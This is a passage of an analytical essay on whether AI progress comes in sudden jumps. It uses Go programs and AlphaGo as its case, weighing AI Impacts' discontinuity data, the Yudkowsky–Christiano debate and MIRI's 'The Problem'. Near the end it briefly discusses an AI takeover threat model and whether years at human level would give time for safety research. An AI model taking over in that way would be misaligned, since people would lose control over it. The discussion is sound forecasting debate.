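Another approach is to ask how often any technology jumps far ahead of its trend. In its discussion of AGI, AI Impacts calls such jumps extremely rare and says it had verified about five of more than ten years. It finds no convincing argument that AGI will be an exception, but treats the question as open. The arguments it considers include that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, and that developers can quickly make many copies of a finished system.

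AI Impacts responds to the argument that easy copying could make AI progress sudden by pointing out that all software is easy to copy, yet new software seldom causes a jump, because people already have many copies of something slightly worse. This reply is weaker when the new software is much better than what it replaces. If DeepMind had released AlphaGo in October 2015, every copy would have replaced a program many hundreds of points weaker. The copying argument therefore depends on whether the first version is far ahead, since copying spreads a jump that has already happened.

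"Extremely rare" is a judgement about technology as a whole, not a measured frequency. AI Impacts could not turn its count of five into a rate because it had no complete list of technologies. Its later investigation could not provide a rate either, because the researchers chose areas where they expected jumps.

The count also depends on the choice of measure. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He said world economic output looks especially smooth because it combines so many separate activities. AI Impacts also counts first successes separately, and these include several of his favourite examples, such as the first aeroplane to fly and the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that nobody had proposed many that resembled what Yudkowsky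 expected from AI.

AI Impacts reasonably defends leaving out first successes by arguing that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. In Go, the first win against a professional did coincide with a jump in a broader measure, playing strength. That jump put Go programs about six years ahead of trend, which was much smaller than the headlines suggested.

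AI Impacts also says it would expect more sudden progress around AGI if recent AI had produced at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Go fits that description, since programmers had been trying to write stronger Go programs for more than forty years. But AlphaGo counts as a substantial jump only if one treats all the versions from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero as a single advance.

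Even if AlphaGo was a sudden jump, one case should not change a forecast very much. Suppose someone believes that 5% of technologies jump, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen one jump in 20 technologies. They then learn that Go jumped, while chess and image recognition did not by the ten-year standard. Their estimate would rise to two in 23, or about 9%. Someone who thinks older technologies are not evidence about AI would count only the three AI cases and put the rate at one in three. Most of the disagreement is about whether other technologies are a good guide to AI, and AlphaGo alone can't settle that.

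### The missing amateurs

Recent writers still use the match, though not always as evidence about speed. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, by Vazquez Nuñez, starts from the match to raise a concern about players handing over their own judgement to programs. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses it to argue that AI progress won't stop for long at human level. It points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, and that AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to far above any human in three days.

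The claim about a year is roughly right. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and never lost a formal match. If "match" means a single game, the change took about 15 months, because AlphaGo lost one game to Lee in March 2016 and then won 60 in a row around the following new year. The three-day figure is less informative because it excludes the thousands of chips that DeepMind probably needed for that run and the years its staff had spent on earlier versions.

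An earlier wording of the essay made the stronger claim that AI vastly outstrips any human as soon as it can do something at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one commenter called this false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing and several other tasks. He said it was mostly true of Go only if the task was to beat one of the thousand best professionals. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic. He noted that if Go programs could play "at all" by 2009, they took about eight years to become vastly better than people, and that chess programs took about forty years from the mid-1960s.

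He then suggested a narrower version, that Go programs had gone straight from being useless as training partners to being far better than any human partner. Another commenter rejected this too, pointing out that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that people did train against it. This commenter thought that by 2014 programs were useful even to players preparing to become professionals.

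In a popular summary by Scott Alexander, a Go program needs an 11-stone handicap to beat a child in 1997 and another beats Lee in 2016. The same commenter considered the summary accurate but said it made progress look more sudden than it was by skipping 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as strong as the best amateurs. Zen's KGS ranks from those years support him.

MIRI's current wording avoids most of this criticism by referring only to the level of top professionals. But the omitted years matter for the argument about AGI. Some critics said that if AI spends several years at about human level before far surpassing it, people will have time to recognise the danger, study the systems and use them for safety research. One thought that three such years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Defenders of the essay replied that such a period might not be enough, and that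 experience with weaker systems may not prepare anyone for the first one powerful enough to be dangerous.

Whether progress in Go looks sudden depends on which people one compares the programs with. Programs took about five years to go from strong amateur level to beating Lee, but only a few months to go from Fan's level to Lee's. For AGI, the relevant comparison would be with the people whose work it could replace. The longer period is the better guide if those are ordinary skilled workers, but the shorter one is better if only the best researchers matter, for example because AI must match them before it can speed up its own development.
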